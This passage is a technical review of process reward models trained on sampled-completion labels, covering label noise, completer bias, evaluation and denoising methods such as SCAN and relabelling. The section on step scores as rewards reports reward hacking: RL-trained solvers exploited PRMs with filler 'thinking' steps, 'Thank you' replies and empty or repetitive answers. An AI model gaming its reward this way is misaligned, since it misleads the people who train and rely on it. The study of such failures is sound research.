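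It is also unclear how much BIS gains from avoiding noise. With a quarter of the data and the InternVL model, the researchers tried several ways of choosing solutions:

| How they chose the quarter | F1 |
|---|---|
| BIS | 65.5 |
| Solutions with both correct and wrong steps first | 64.7 |
| Lowest average soft label | 64.2 |
| Random | 63.4 |
| Highest R (most reliable positive labels) | 62.8 |

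Choosing the most reliable positives gave the worst result, probably because solutions with a high R tend to be easy ones with few errors to learn from. Most of the gain over random selection comes from prioritizing the 7.67% of solutions that contain both positive and negative steps. Selecting for reliability as well adds another 0.8 points. But changing the constant in the BIS formula from 0.05 to 0.02 or 0.08 lowers the score by 0.6 points, so that gain is weak evidence that reliability matters.

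BIS selects a larger share of the solutions with R between about 0.2 and 0.6 than of those with R close to 1, so it doesn't simply avoid doubtful positives. Under its formula, a six-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.19 × R, which is higher than the 0.05 of a flawless solution whenever R is above about 0.26.

### Do PRMs actually memorise the noise?

Researchers often say that reward models overfit to sampling noise, but they usually don't test this. Li and colleagues write that training on K/N "might lead to overfitting to sample noise", and give this as a reason for using a loss based on the counts. Their PRM picks better solutions in best-of-16 tests, but the selection also uses the PRM's estimate of its own reliability, so the gain doesn't show that training with the new loss reduces overfitting to noise.

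*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* found that soft labels did worse than hard ones on VisualProcessBench, scoring 61.5 against 65.1 with InternVL and 62.2 against 65.6 with Qwen. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each PRM, so a poor cut-off is unlikely to explain the difference. They suggest that soft labels encourage the PRM to fit sampling noise, but these PRMs were trained on each solution only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise individual counts. A simpler explanation is that a correct step on a hard problem can have a lower success rate than a wrong step on an easy one, so no single cut-off separates correct steps from wrong ones.

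Training on the same data repeatedly provides better evidence. The same team trained a PRM for four passes on a random quarter of the data, which gave it as many updates as one pass over the full dataset. Its benchmark score declined slightly late in training. The decline is consistent with memorisation, but the PRM could have memorised the problems, the wording of the solutions or the completer's mistakes as well as the sampling noise in the counts.

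Ding and colleagues report a stronger effect. When they trained on sampled labels without correction, the PRM "quickly overfits to noisy samples", according to their training curves. With their remedies, which include softer labels just before the first 0, the scores kept improving. But they attribute the noise mainly to the completer's limits. A PRM could also get worse at finding errors as it got better at predicting the completer's success rate, without memorising any unlucky counts.

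*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* relies on the opposite assumption, that a PRM does not memorise all its training labels. After a first round of training, the researchers replace a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two disagree strongly, which can only work if the PRM has failed to fit some of the labels. This method should be good at catching unlucky counts, because similar prefixes with normal counts move the score towards q, but much worse at catching the completer's systematic mistakes, because similar prefixes have the same wrong labels.

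New counts for old prefixes would separate the two explanations. Suppose the PRM's score has moved a fraction λ of the way from the true rate to the recorded label, so that r = q + λ(y − q). Write v for the sampling variance q(1 − q)/N. The average squared error is then

(1 − λ)²v on the recorded labels

(1 + λ²)v on new counts from the same completer.

The difference is 2λv, which is zero if the PRM has learned none of the sampling noise in the counts and 2v if it has memorised the counts completely. Completer bias does not affect the difference, because the same completer produces both counts. Any other error in the score also cancels if it is unrelated to the sampling noise.

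For the VisualPRM data, v averages at most 0.0077, so complete memorisation would produce a difference of up to 0.015. Resampling 5,000 training prefixes with N = 16 should be enough to detect this. That would take 80,000 completions, less than 0.2% of the roughly 51 million used for the original labels.

Park and colleagues already have most of what such a test needs. To measure how well PRM scores predict success, they sampled eight solutions to each validation question and eight completions from every prefix. These solutions were new, so the PRM had no recorded labels for them that it could have memorised. The test also needs completions sampled in the same way from prefixes in the PRM's own training set.

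## How reward models trained on these labels perform

Which labels produce the best PRM depends on which of the two standard tests is used, ProcessBench or best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct separately on labels from sampled completions, from a language model that read the solutions, and from people. The model trained on labels from sampled completions scored lowest of the three on ProcessBench and highest on best-of-8.

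### One base model, three kinds of label

The sampled and the judged labels cover the same 860,000 examples, whose solutions Qwen2-Math-Instruct models wrote. The sampled labels are hard labels based on N = 8 completions per step from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models. For the judged labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, checked the steps in turn. The human labels come from PRM800K, which had 264,000 examples left after the team removed overlaps with the test problems. A fourth PRM, trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* data, shows how much sampled labels can differ from one dataset to another.

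| Labels | Examples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judged by a language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Majority voting, which uses no reward model, reached 66.2% on the same best-of-8 test, higher than all four PRMs. A perfect selector would have reached 74.7%.

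The ProcessBench averages conceal a strong effect of difficulty. This is the F1 for each source of problems:

| Problems | Sampled (Qwen team's data) | Judged | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |

Sampled labels did best on grade-school problems and worst on everything harder. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on them passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for judged labels and 87.3% for human ones. We would expect this if the completers often failed to solve hard problems from correct prefixes. The PRM also found only 12.7% of the errors in erroneous solutions, probably in part because it rejected correct steps before reaching the real mistake.

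But the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data had the opposite problem on OlympiadBench, passing nearly all the correct solutions but finding even fewer errors. So sampled labels can make a PRM either too strict or too lenient. The PRM trained on human labels did best on both Olympiad-level sets, even though those labels covered only MATH problems.

The experiment does not separate sampling error from completer bias, because replacing sampled labels with a judge's verdicts removes both and adds the judge's own mistakes. The human labels also cover different problems and solutions. A cleaner test would keep the 860,000 solutions, raise N to 64 and train on soft labels, so that any improvement in F1 would come from lower sampling error.

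Zhang and colleagues also trained on 3 million sampled examples and got an F1 of 40.2, compared with 40.1 for 860,000. This suggests that sampling error was not the main problem, because independent errors should partly average out in a larger dataset, while completer bias and the upward shift in hard labels at N = 8 would remain. The evidence is weak, since the larger set may have had a different mix of problems. The result still counts against the team's suggestion that the gap between 28.9 and 40.1 shows the benefit of more data. The datasets behind those two scores also differ in their completers and problems, which could explain the gap.

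### What best-of-n hides

Best-of-8 evaluation checks only the final answer of the solution the PRM chooses, and sampled labels are based on the same kind of check. If only one of the eight solutions reaches the right answer, and it does so through an unjustified step, a PRM that misses the problem gets full credit, while one that detects it will probably choose another solution and get none.

Solutions with right answers often contain flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues read a random sample of right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model that wrote the candidates for their best-of-8 test. They found flawed reasoning in 5.1% of them on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

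They then took the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, and measured how often each PRM identified that step:

| Training labels | Wrong step identified | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Sampled (Qwen team's data) | 22.2% | 65.9% |
| Judged | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| Human | 38.2% | 64.9% |
| Sampled, then filtered for agreement with a judge | 53.9% | 67.6% |

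Unfiltered sampled labels can be expected to give low rates, because a flawed step that still leads to the right answer is usually labeled 1. The percentages are averages over the four sources of problems, so seven GSM8K cases count as much as 259 from Omni-MATH. Weighting every case equally gives 3.6% for the *Math-Shepherd* data, 33% for human labels and 56% for filtered labels.

Zhang and colleagues argue that tolerance for flawed reasoning inflates best-of-8 scores, and the three middle rows fit this explanation. The other two rows don't, because the PRM that missed the most flawed steps had the lowest best-of-8 score and the PRM that caught the most had the highest. Tolerance may help a little, but a PRM can do well on best-of-8 without it.

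The reversal is also small. Training on human labels gives an average score across seven benchmarks that is one point lower than training on sampled labels. About 0.7 of that point comes from Minerva Math, where the difference is 13 questions out of 272. The sampled labels had another advantage, because Qwen2.5-Math models wrote both the completions used for labeling and the test solutions, while the human-labeled solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4.

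The team took the position of each PRM's lowest score as further evidence that PRMs drift towards scoring outcomes. The lowest score fell on the final step in 44.5% of solutions for the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM and 42.2% for Skywork-PRM-7B, another public model. The share was 26.8% for the PRM trained on human labels and 17.5% for the one trained on filtered labels.

These shares don't follow the type of label closely. When the Qwen team trained its own base model on the *Math-Shepherd* data, the share was only 9.8%, well below the share for human labels. A high share is also not necessarily a fault in a model of success rates. Once a solution states a wrong final answer, its success rate is zero, so a PRM that had learned success rates perfectly would always reach its lowest score by the end of such a solution.

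### Combining the step scores

If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is right. Taking the lowest score is a cruder version of the same idea, since one wrong step makes the solution wrong. The last score alone would be a poor summary, because PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them isn't trained to score valid steps that follow a mistake.

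A success rate already takes account of everything written so far. Compare two solutions to the same problem, with these success rates after each step:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Lowest | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an unusual method that works | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| B, a familiar method that ends in doubt | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

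A ranks above B only when they are compared by their last scores. B ranks higher by the lowest score and by the product, because both count against A the risk that the completer would fail after A's first step, although A has already got past that point.

Zhang and colleagues tried all three methods on best-of-8:

| Labels | Lowest | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, hard, 860,000 | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
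| Sampled, hard, 3 million | 64.0% | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Sampled, soft, 3 million | 63.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Sampled, hard (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Judged | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Human | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

Scoring each solution by its last step works best for all four sets of sampled labels, and scoring it by its lowest-scoring step works best for the other two sets. With the lowest score, human labels beat the 860,000 sampled ones by 1.5 points, so the reversal between the two tests disappears. With the last score, those sampled labels beat the human ones by 2 points, and both large sets of hard labels now do better than majority voting. But the last step's label only records whether the final answer is right, so a PRM used this way works as an ORM.

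The rule is less reliable outside this comparison. When the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote the solutions, the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data scored between 69.3% and 69.5% with all three methods. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, a public model also trained on sampled labels, scored nearly three points lower with the last score than with the product. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless adopts the distinction, using the last score for Skywork's PRMs, which estimate the chance of success, and the lowest score for the Qwen team's PRM, which looks for the first error.

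The lowest step score in a solution is also the one most likely to be too low by chance. If ten equally sound steps have scores with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest will be about 0.15 below the true value on average. With five steps it will be about 0.12 below, so the error is slightly larger for longer solutions.

### How selection magnifies errors

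Choosing the highest-scoring solution favors candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, and the PRM's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected maximum of 16 standard normal variables is 1.77, so the winner's score is about 0.18 too high on average. The average overestimate is 0.14 for 8 candidates, 0.23 for 64 and 0.28 for 256.

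This matters when the winning score is treated as a probability, for instance to decide whether to keep sampling. Errors can make the choice worse only when the candidates differ in quality. If one right solution should score 0.7 and every wrong one should score 0.5, then with errors of the same size, the right one scores highest 92% of the time against one wrong solution, 59% against 15 and 38% against 63. An error shared equally by all the candidates does not change their order.

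Sampling more candidates adds both correct and wrong solutions. If the proportion of correct solutions stays the same and the PRM's scoring errors follow the same normal distribution for both groups, accuracy rises with the number of candidates. A fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the PRM gives very high scores to a few wrong solutions, which a larger sample is more likely to include.

*Math-Shepherd* reports that, with up to 256 candidate solutions per problem, accuracy rose with the number of candidates when both the solver and the reward model had 70 billion parameters, but tended to fall when both had 7 billion. Using a small reward model to choose among a large model's solutions gave worse results than majority voting. Reward models may overrate some solutions partly because completions from a flawed step usually still reach the correct answer, which gives that step a high label.

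### Step scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model than best-of-n, because the solver changes in response to the scores and can learn to write whatever the PRM overrates, including text that never appeared among ordinary samples.

Early results were good. In 2023 Wang, Li and colleagues used their *Math-Shepherd* PRM as the reward for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave a reward at the end of each step. They compared this with PPO using an ORM:

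| Model and test | Before | PPO with ORM | PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

The PRM led in all four cases, although its smallest lead, 0.8 points, is about what chance alone could produce on 5,000 questions. Reinforcement learning also made the PRM less useful for choosing solutions. On 500 MATH problems, using the PRM to pick from 256 of Mistral-7B's solutions scored 2.2 points higher than majority voting before the training and 1.2 points lower afterwards. The team attributes this to the PRM being too weak to supervise the improved solver.

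Later work found more serious failures, which *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the usual practice of summing the rewards for all remaining steps. Summing makes a small constant error grow with the number of steps. If a PRM overrates each filler step by 0.1, twenty such steps add 2 to the total, more than the reward for a correct final answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same explanation.

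Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores collapsed by training step 25. The model had learned to write introductory "thinking" steps, which the PRM scored highly, without solving the problem. By training step 80, its average on five benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with the lowest of the remaining scores, which extra solution steps cannot raise. Training was then stable for more than 200 steps.

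At about training step 270, the rewards rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The model had begun to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues point out that a PRM scores steps in order, so its score for a harmless opening cannot reflect that nothing follows. The lowest-score rule may also have encouraged short replies, since another step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

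As a remedy, they checked final answers on a tenth of the 8,000 training problems and relied on the PRM for the rest. This combination had the best average on all three base models they tried. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 53.3, compared with 48.3 for training on checked answers alone. The paper reports 49.3 for the PRM alone, but the five scores it lists average 48.3. Most of the combination's lead comes from AMC23, a competition set with 40 problems, where it solved nine more. The PRM's clearer benefit was speed, because training with it matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% as many steps.

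Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, so Monte Carlo labels did not cause these failures. Tiwari and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with public PRMs. Models trained on step scores alone earned rewards above 0.9 while answering fewer than 4% of problems correctly. Noisy labels may make exploitation easier, but neither study compares PRMs with cleaner and noisier labels under the same training.

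Theory suggests a different way to turn success rates into rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the change in success rate from one step to the next is a valid step reward for any completer, while the success rate itself can lead training astray. Write r₀ for the score of the problem alone and rₜ for the score after step t. The changes over M steps add up to

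(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (r_M − r_(M−1)) = r_M − r₀.

When each step's reward is the change in success rate, the intermediate rates cancel in the total. If r_M is the checked outcome, 1 or 0, the total is the outcome minus a constant for that problem, so a solver can raise its expected total only by answering correctly more often. Adding up the success rates themselves can give a wrong solution a higher total than a right one. A right solution with rates of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 totals 3.2, while a wrong one that stays at 0.6 for nine steps and ends at 0 totals 5.4.

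The cancellation also limits the damage from sampling error, because a noisy count in the middle of a solution moves credit from one step to its neighbour without changing the total. But if r_M comes from a learned PRM instead of a check, the solver can still gain reward from a final score that is too high.

Other methods keep the reward closer to checked answers. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), VinePPO samples new completions from the model being trained and uses their average result as the value of each prefix. The completer and the solver are then the same model, which removes the mismatch between their success rates but leaves the sampling error. It also requires sampling completions throughout training. PRIME uses checked outcomes to update its step-reward model as the solver changes. Posterior-GRPO, a method for code described in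 *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), makes the reward for reasoning depend on whether the program runs correctly.

Training can also fail when answers are checked. In one run by Cheng and colleagues that combined checked answers with doubled step rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five steps. The PRM did not flag these solutions because its training data contained nothing like them.

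### Do labels from final answers still supervise the process?

According to Jia and colleagues, judging steps helps to locate the error in a failed solution and to catch mistakes in solutions that still reach the right answer. Sampled labels help to locate errors, but they often miss mistakes that don't change the answer.

Locating errors is arguably enough. In *Math-Shepherd*, the PRM chose better solutions than an ORM trained on the same problems. Choosing among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM reached 44.5% accuracy against the ORM's 40.4% when LLaMA2-70B generated the solutions, and 47.0% against 45.3% when DeepSeek-67B did. It was also about 4 points ahead when both reward models had only 10,000 training examples. These comparisons leave out the compute used to sample the PRM's completions, which could have generated many more solutions for the ORM. Still, they show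 that sampling can extract useful information about steps from final answers.

Jia and colleagues go further and argue that final results contain nearly all the information training needs. They prove that learning from final results is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, if the training data cover the relevant steps well enough. That factor can be large. In one of their bounds, the error is proportional to M^1.5 divided by the square root of the number of solutions, where M is the number of steps, so doubling M requires eight times as many solutions to keep the same guarantee. The proof also assumes that the final result is the sum of the true step rewards. If step rewards are meant to represent correctness, a solution that reaches the right answer by luck despite a wrong step breaks this assumption.

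Lightman and colleagues used a large PRM as a stand-in for human labellers and trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label: the large PRM's verdict on each step, its verdict on the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. In a best-of-500 test, the models trained on step verdicts did best at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts came second, clearly ahead of those trained on answer checks.

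Results depended both on whether the large PRM graded each step or only the whole solution, and on whether whole solutions were labeled by the large PRM or by checking the final answer. Sampled step labels grade each step, but they still rely entirely on final answers for evidence. Lightman and colleagues caution that faulty reasoning may lead to correct answers unusually often in MATH, which would exaggerate the weakness of final-answer checking.

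A reward model can also learn to find some errors without any step labels. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, by giving it each prefix as if it were a finished solution. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, close to the 40.1 of the PRM trained on 860,000 examples with sampled step labels. The ORM is about ten times larger, so the comparison isn't fair, but the similar scores suggest that sampled step labels may be less distinct from outcome labels than they appear.

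The strongest reason to want independent evidence is that solvers adapt to what the reward doesn't check. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, conjectures that rewarding only final answers encourages models to guess an answer and then check it, because this earns the same reward as deriving it. The paper proposes penalising the process as well as the outcome, but has not tested this in training. A PRM trained on sampled labels would probably be a poor source of such penalties, because completions sampled after a correct guess usually reach the right answer, which gives the guess a high label. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

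How much this matters depends on the problems, since right answers rarely rest on flawed reasoning in GSM8K but often do in Omni-MATH.

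## Filtering, reweighting and modelling the noise

Doubling N reduces each label's sampling error by 29% but does not change the completer bias, so several groups have tried other fixes. Some discard or change suspicious labels before training. Others change the loss so that the PRM also learns to estimate how reliable its scores are, or adjust the scores afterwards for a weaker solver.

### Keeping what a judge confirms

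Consensus filtering keeps a solution only if the sampled labels and a judge agree on its first error, or agree that it has none. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and trained on the hard labels of the solutions that remained.

The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 examples. The PRM trained on those examples scored about the same on ProcessBench as the one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000, which had an F1 of 46.5. The PRM trained on unfiltered sampled labels scored well below both, at 40.1. The three PRMs hardly differed on best-of-8.

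Agreement between the two verdicts is strong evidence if their errors are independent. A ten-step solution has eleven possible verdicts. Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time, the counts are right 45% of the time, and wrong verdicts are spread evenly over the other ten. Both are right in 27% of cases, and both make the same mistake in 0.4 × 0.55 / 10 = 2.2%. The filter would keep 29% of the solutions, and 92% of those would have the right label. Real errors are less independent. For example, when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, the counts usually indicate no error, and the judge may well miss the flaw too.

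The filter relies on the judge to address both sampling error and completer bias. Since the surviving hard labels match the judge's, the filtered set is a subset of the judge's dataset, and the counts only determine which examples are kept. The result can be attributed to the counts only if a PRM trained on a random 40% of the judge's labels does worse. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison, and their F1 for sampled labels barely changed between 860,000 and 3 million examples, so a random 40% might have done nearly as well.

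Ding and colleagues provide better evidence that the counts matter. They built two filtered datasets of 100,000 examples, both with the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the judge. The PRM reached an F1 of 52.5 with ordinary sampled labels and 60.8 with labels from their own method, SCAN. Since the judge was the same, the better sampled labels account for the difference.

The 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen team's final PRM, trained on the 1.5 million filtered examples, also did better than its judge. It reached an F1 of 73.5, while the 72-billion-parameter judge scores 61.2 on the same test. A filter can produce this result if the counts reveal some of the judge's mistakes. The gain of more than 25 points over the first filtering experiment is harder to explain. The main reported difference is a fourfold increase in the number of examples, which seems too small to have had such an effect.

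Filtering discards most of the sampled completions. A ten-step solution takes 72 completions, so with 40% of solutions surviving, each one kept requires 180. Solutions with wrong answers could be checked with only 16 completions by running the judge first and then sampling from two prefixes, the one ending at the step the judge rejects and the one before it. The first should have no successes and the second should have some. This check would miss a 0 at an earlier step, but a 0 followed by successes is often a false negative.

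### Correcting for the completer's ability

SCAN does without a judge. Its main ingredient is the completer's success rate on the question alone, which the earlier account of its noise measurements called self-confidence. Write s for this rate. Ding and colleagues estimate it from 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH questions, then proceed as follows:

1. Drop questions with a low s, where most false negatives occur.
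2. On questions with a high s, accept solutions with right answers as correct throughout.
3. For solutions with wrong answers, sample eight completions per step, stopping at the first step with no successes. Call this step f.
4. Label steps more than two places before f as 1.
5. Label the remaining steps min((K/N)/s, 1).

Suppose s = 0.6 and the counts for a six-step solution are 7, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0, so that f = 6. Steps 1 to 3 get a label of 1. Step 4 gets 0.375/0.6 = 0.63, step 5 gets 0.125/0.6 = 0.21, and step 6 gets 0. If the real error was in step 5 and a single completion repaired it, 0.21 is much closer to the correct label of 0 than the hard label of 1 is. On a harder question, with s = 0.3, the same counts would give step 5 a label of 0.42 and step 4 a label of 1, because three successes in eight are a good result for a completer that usually fails.

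Both changes to the labels address completer bias. Dividing by s compensates for a weak completer, and the soft labels just before f allow for repairs. Neither reduces sampling error, and the division increases it. With eight completions and q = 0.375, the standard error of K/N is 0.17, and dividing by 0.6 raises it to 0.29 before labels are capped at 1. The cap also lowers the average label. If a harmless step leaves the success rate at 0.5 and s is also 0.5, the label should be 1, but with eight completions it averages 0.86.

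Dividing by s can also give late errors high labels. Near the end of a solution, a correct prefix might have q = 0.95. If the next step is wrong and lowers q to 0.6, dividing by s = 0.6 still gives a label of about 1. Comparing q with its value at the previous step would catch this drop but add noise. The estimate of s comes from at least 64 solutions, so its standard error is at most about 0.06. Ding and colleagues found that a more precise estimate helps. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, using 128 solutions per question instead of 64 improved both best-of-8 and ProcessBench results.

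SCAN's main result is a rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, when asked to find the errors without PRM training. Fairer baselines are the 28.9 and 40.1 that the same model reached after training on ordinary sampled labels, although the training solutions also differed from SCAN's. In an ablation on the larger SCAN dataset, the soft labels near f and the division by s each improved scores on both tests.

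| Training labels | Examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 1.5-billion-parameter completer | 101,000 | 56.8 | 69.1% |
| SCAN, three completers | 197,000 | 59.1 | 70.1% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 69.3% |

The lead over human labels comes from the easier problems. On GSM8K, the larger SCAN dataset gives an F1 of 80.9, compared with 68.2 for human labels, but on OlympiadBench it gives 45.9, compared with 50.7. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN-trained PRM passes only 47.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. Dropping hard questions may be part of the reason, because it removes false negatives but also means the PRM is trained on few correct solutions to problems that are hard for the completer.

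Ding and colleagues also applied SCAN's denoising to ProcessBench solutions. The share of solutions with a misplaced first error fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Dividing counts by s doesn't change which step is the first with a count of 0, so this improvement must come mostly from filtering out solutions. The reduction would be less useful if the filter kept only a small part of the data.

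According to the abstract, the method uses 6% of the inference compute that ordinary sampled labels need. If the comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter completer, the smaller model alone would cut the compute to about a fifth, and accepting right-answer solutions without sampling could explain much of the rest of the reduction. The larger dataset took 374.5 GPU-hours in all.

SCAN still depends on correct reference answers. Adding some synthetic problems to the training data made the PRM much worse, and Ding and colleagues suspect that many of them had wrong answers or no solution. On such problems, a correct prefix is labelled 0 however able the completer is.

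### Relabelling with the PRM's own scores

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* starts with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps, each with a hard label from eight completions. It then corrects these labels in two stages.

In the first stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reads every successful completion and decides whether the completion explicitly revises the step being labelled. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This removes one kind of completer bias, in which a wrong step gets credit because later steps repair it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, this stage raised agreement with the PRM800K human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%.

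The second stage, noise-aware iterative training, uses no judge:

1. Train a PRM on the current labels.
2. Score every step in the training set.
3. Where the score r and the label y differ by more than a threshold δ, replace y with r.
4. Train again on the new labels.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a smaller δ.

The researchers did this three times, with δ at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the results for a PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with best-of-8 averages for two solvers.

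| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, 14-billion-parameter solver | Best-of-8, 3-billion-parameter solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions, uncorrected | 30.4 | 71.5% | 60.4% |
| After the judge's corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% | 63.2% |
| After three rounds of relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| Majority voting, no PRM | – | 75.8% | 66.3% |

The accuracies listed for the middle PRM give an F1 of 47.0, not the reported 44.3, so the judge's share of the gain may be slightly larger than it appears. On best-of-8, the final PRM only matches majority voting with the larger solver and does worse than it with the smaller one.

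Relabelling strengthens the majority label among similar steps. For example, consider a group of correct prefixes with q = 0.2 that the PRM can't tell apart. With N = 8, 83% of them are labelled 1, and a PRM that learns the average scores them all 0.83. In the first round, the labels of 0 differ from this score by more than δ = 0.3, so they become 0.83, while the labels of 1 stay the same. The average label rises to 0.97. Nothing changes in the second round. In the third, δ is 0.1, so the labels of 0.83 become 0.97, which brings the average above 0.99 and almost eliminates the false negatives.

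Now suppose the prefixes are wrong and the completer repairs them 20% of the time. The labels have the same distribution, so the procedure makes the same changes, but this time it erases the few labels that were right. When the completer's bias makes most labels wrong, each round increases the PRM's confidence in the wrong label.

The researchers justify the rule by saying that little noise remains after the judge's corrections, so a strong disagreement between a score and a label is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad score. This is doubtful, because they found that about 31% of the corrected labels still disagreed with human ones on PRM800K. The results still suggest that good changes outnumbered bad ones. However, the final PRM also had more training, so a useful control would be to train for the same number of rounds without changing any labels.

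The second stage mainly targeted false negatives, but the share of correct OlympiadBench solutions that the PRM passed did not improve (61.2% before and 60.5% after). Its accuracy at locating errors on that benchmark rose from 22.5% to 35.8%. Fewer false alarms on early steps would help the PRM locate errors, since a PRM that stops too early misses the real error, but they should also have led it to pass more correct solutions.

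A single score proves little, as the two worked cases described earlier show. For the false claim that 481 is prime, the score fell from 88.9 to 42.6 after the judge's corrections and to 35.8 after relabelling, as intended. For the correct conversion of a base-3 number, the score rose from 40.3 to 90.6 after the judge's corrections alone. But the judge can only change successes to failures, so it cannot have raised that step's label. This supports the earlier explanation that the low score was a prediction error.

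### Fitting the count instead of the fraction

BetaPRM, the model that Li and colleagues train on counts, leaves the labels alone and changes what the PRM predicts. At each step it outputs a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which expresses how closely the success rate should lie to μ. Together they define a Beta distribution for q with parameters α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ:

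density of q = qᵅ⁻¹(1 − q)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β).

Here B(α, β) is the integral of the numerator from 0 to 1, which makes the total probability 1. Given q, the count K is binomial. Multiplying the two and integrating over q gives the probability of the count:

Pr(K) = C(N, K) / B(α, β) × ∫ qᴷ⁺ᵅ⁻¹(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᴷ⁺ᵝ⁻¹ dq = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β).

This is the Beta-binomial distribution, and the loss is −ln Pr(K). Suppose that 2 of 8 completions succeeded and the PRM had predicted μ = 0.75 with little confidence, κ = 4. Then α = 3 and β = 1, and

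Pr(K = 2) = 28 × B(5, 7) / B(3, 1) = 28 × (1/2310) / (1/3) = 0.036,

so the loss is 3.31. With κ = 40 and the same mean, α = 30 and β = 10, the probability falls to 0.0074 and the loss rises to 4.91. The table adds a prediction whose mean matches the count.

| Predicted mean | Loss at κ = 4 | Loss at κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (equal to K/N) | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 0.75 | 3.31 | 4.91 |

A high κ lowers the loss by 0.51 when the predicted mean is right and raises it by 1.59 when the mean is far off. The PRM therefore minimizes its loss by using a high κ only where it can predict counts well.

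Li and colleagues contrast fitting a count with fitting the fraction K/N as if it were exact, but the two methods differ less than this suggests. As κ approaches infinity, the Beta-binomial becomes a binomial, whose loss is N times the cross-entropy for the soft label plus a constant. When N is 16 for every step, as in the VisualPRM data, standard training on soft labels therefore already fits the counts under a binomial model. A count-based loss would matter more if N varied, because it would give a step with 64 completions more weight than a step with 8.

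The new element is κ. Under the Beta-binomial distribution, the variance of the soft label is

μ(1 − μ)/N × [1 + (N − 1)/(κ + 1)].

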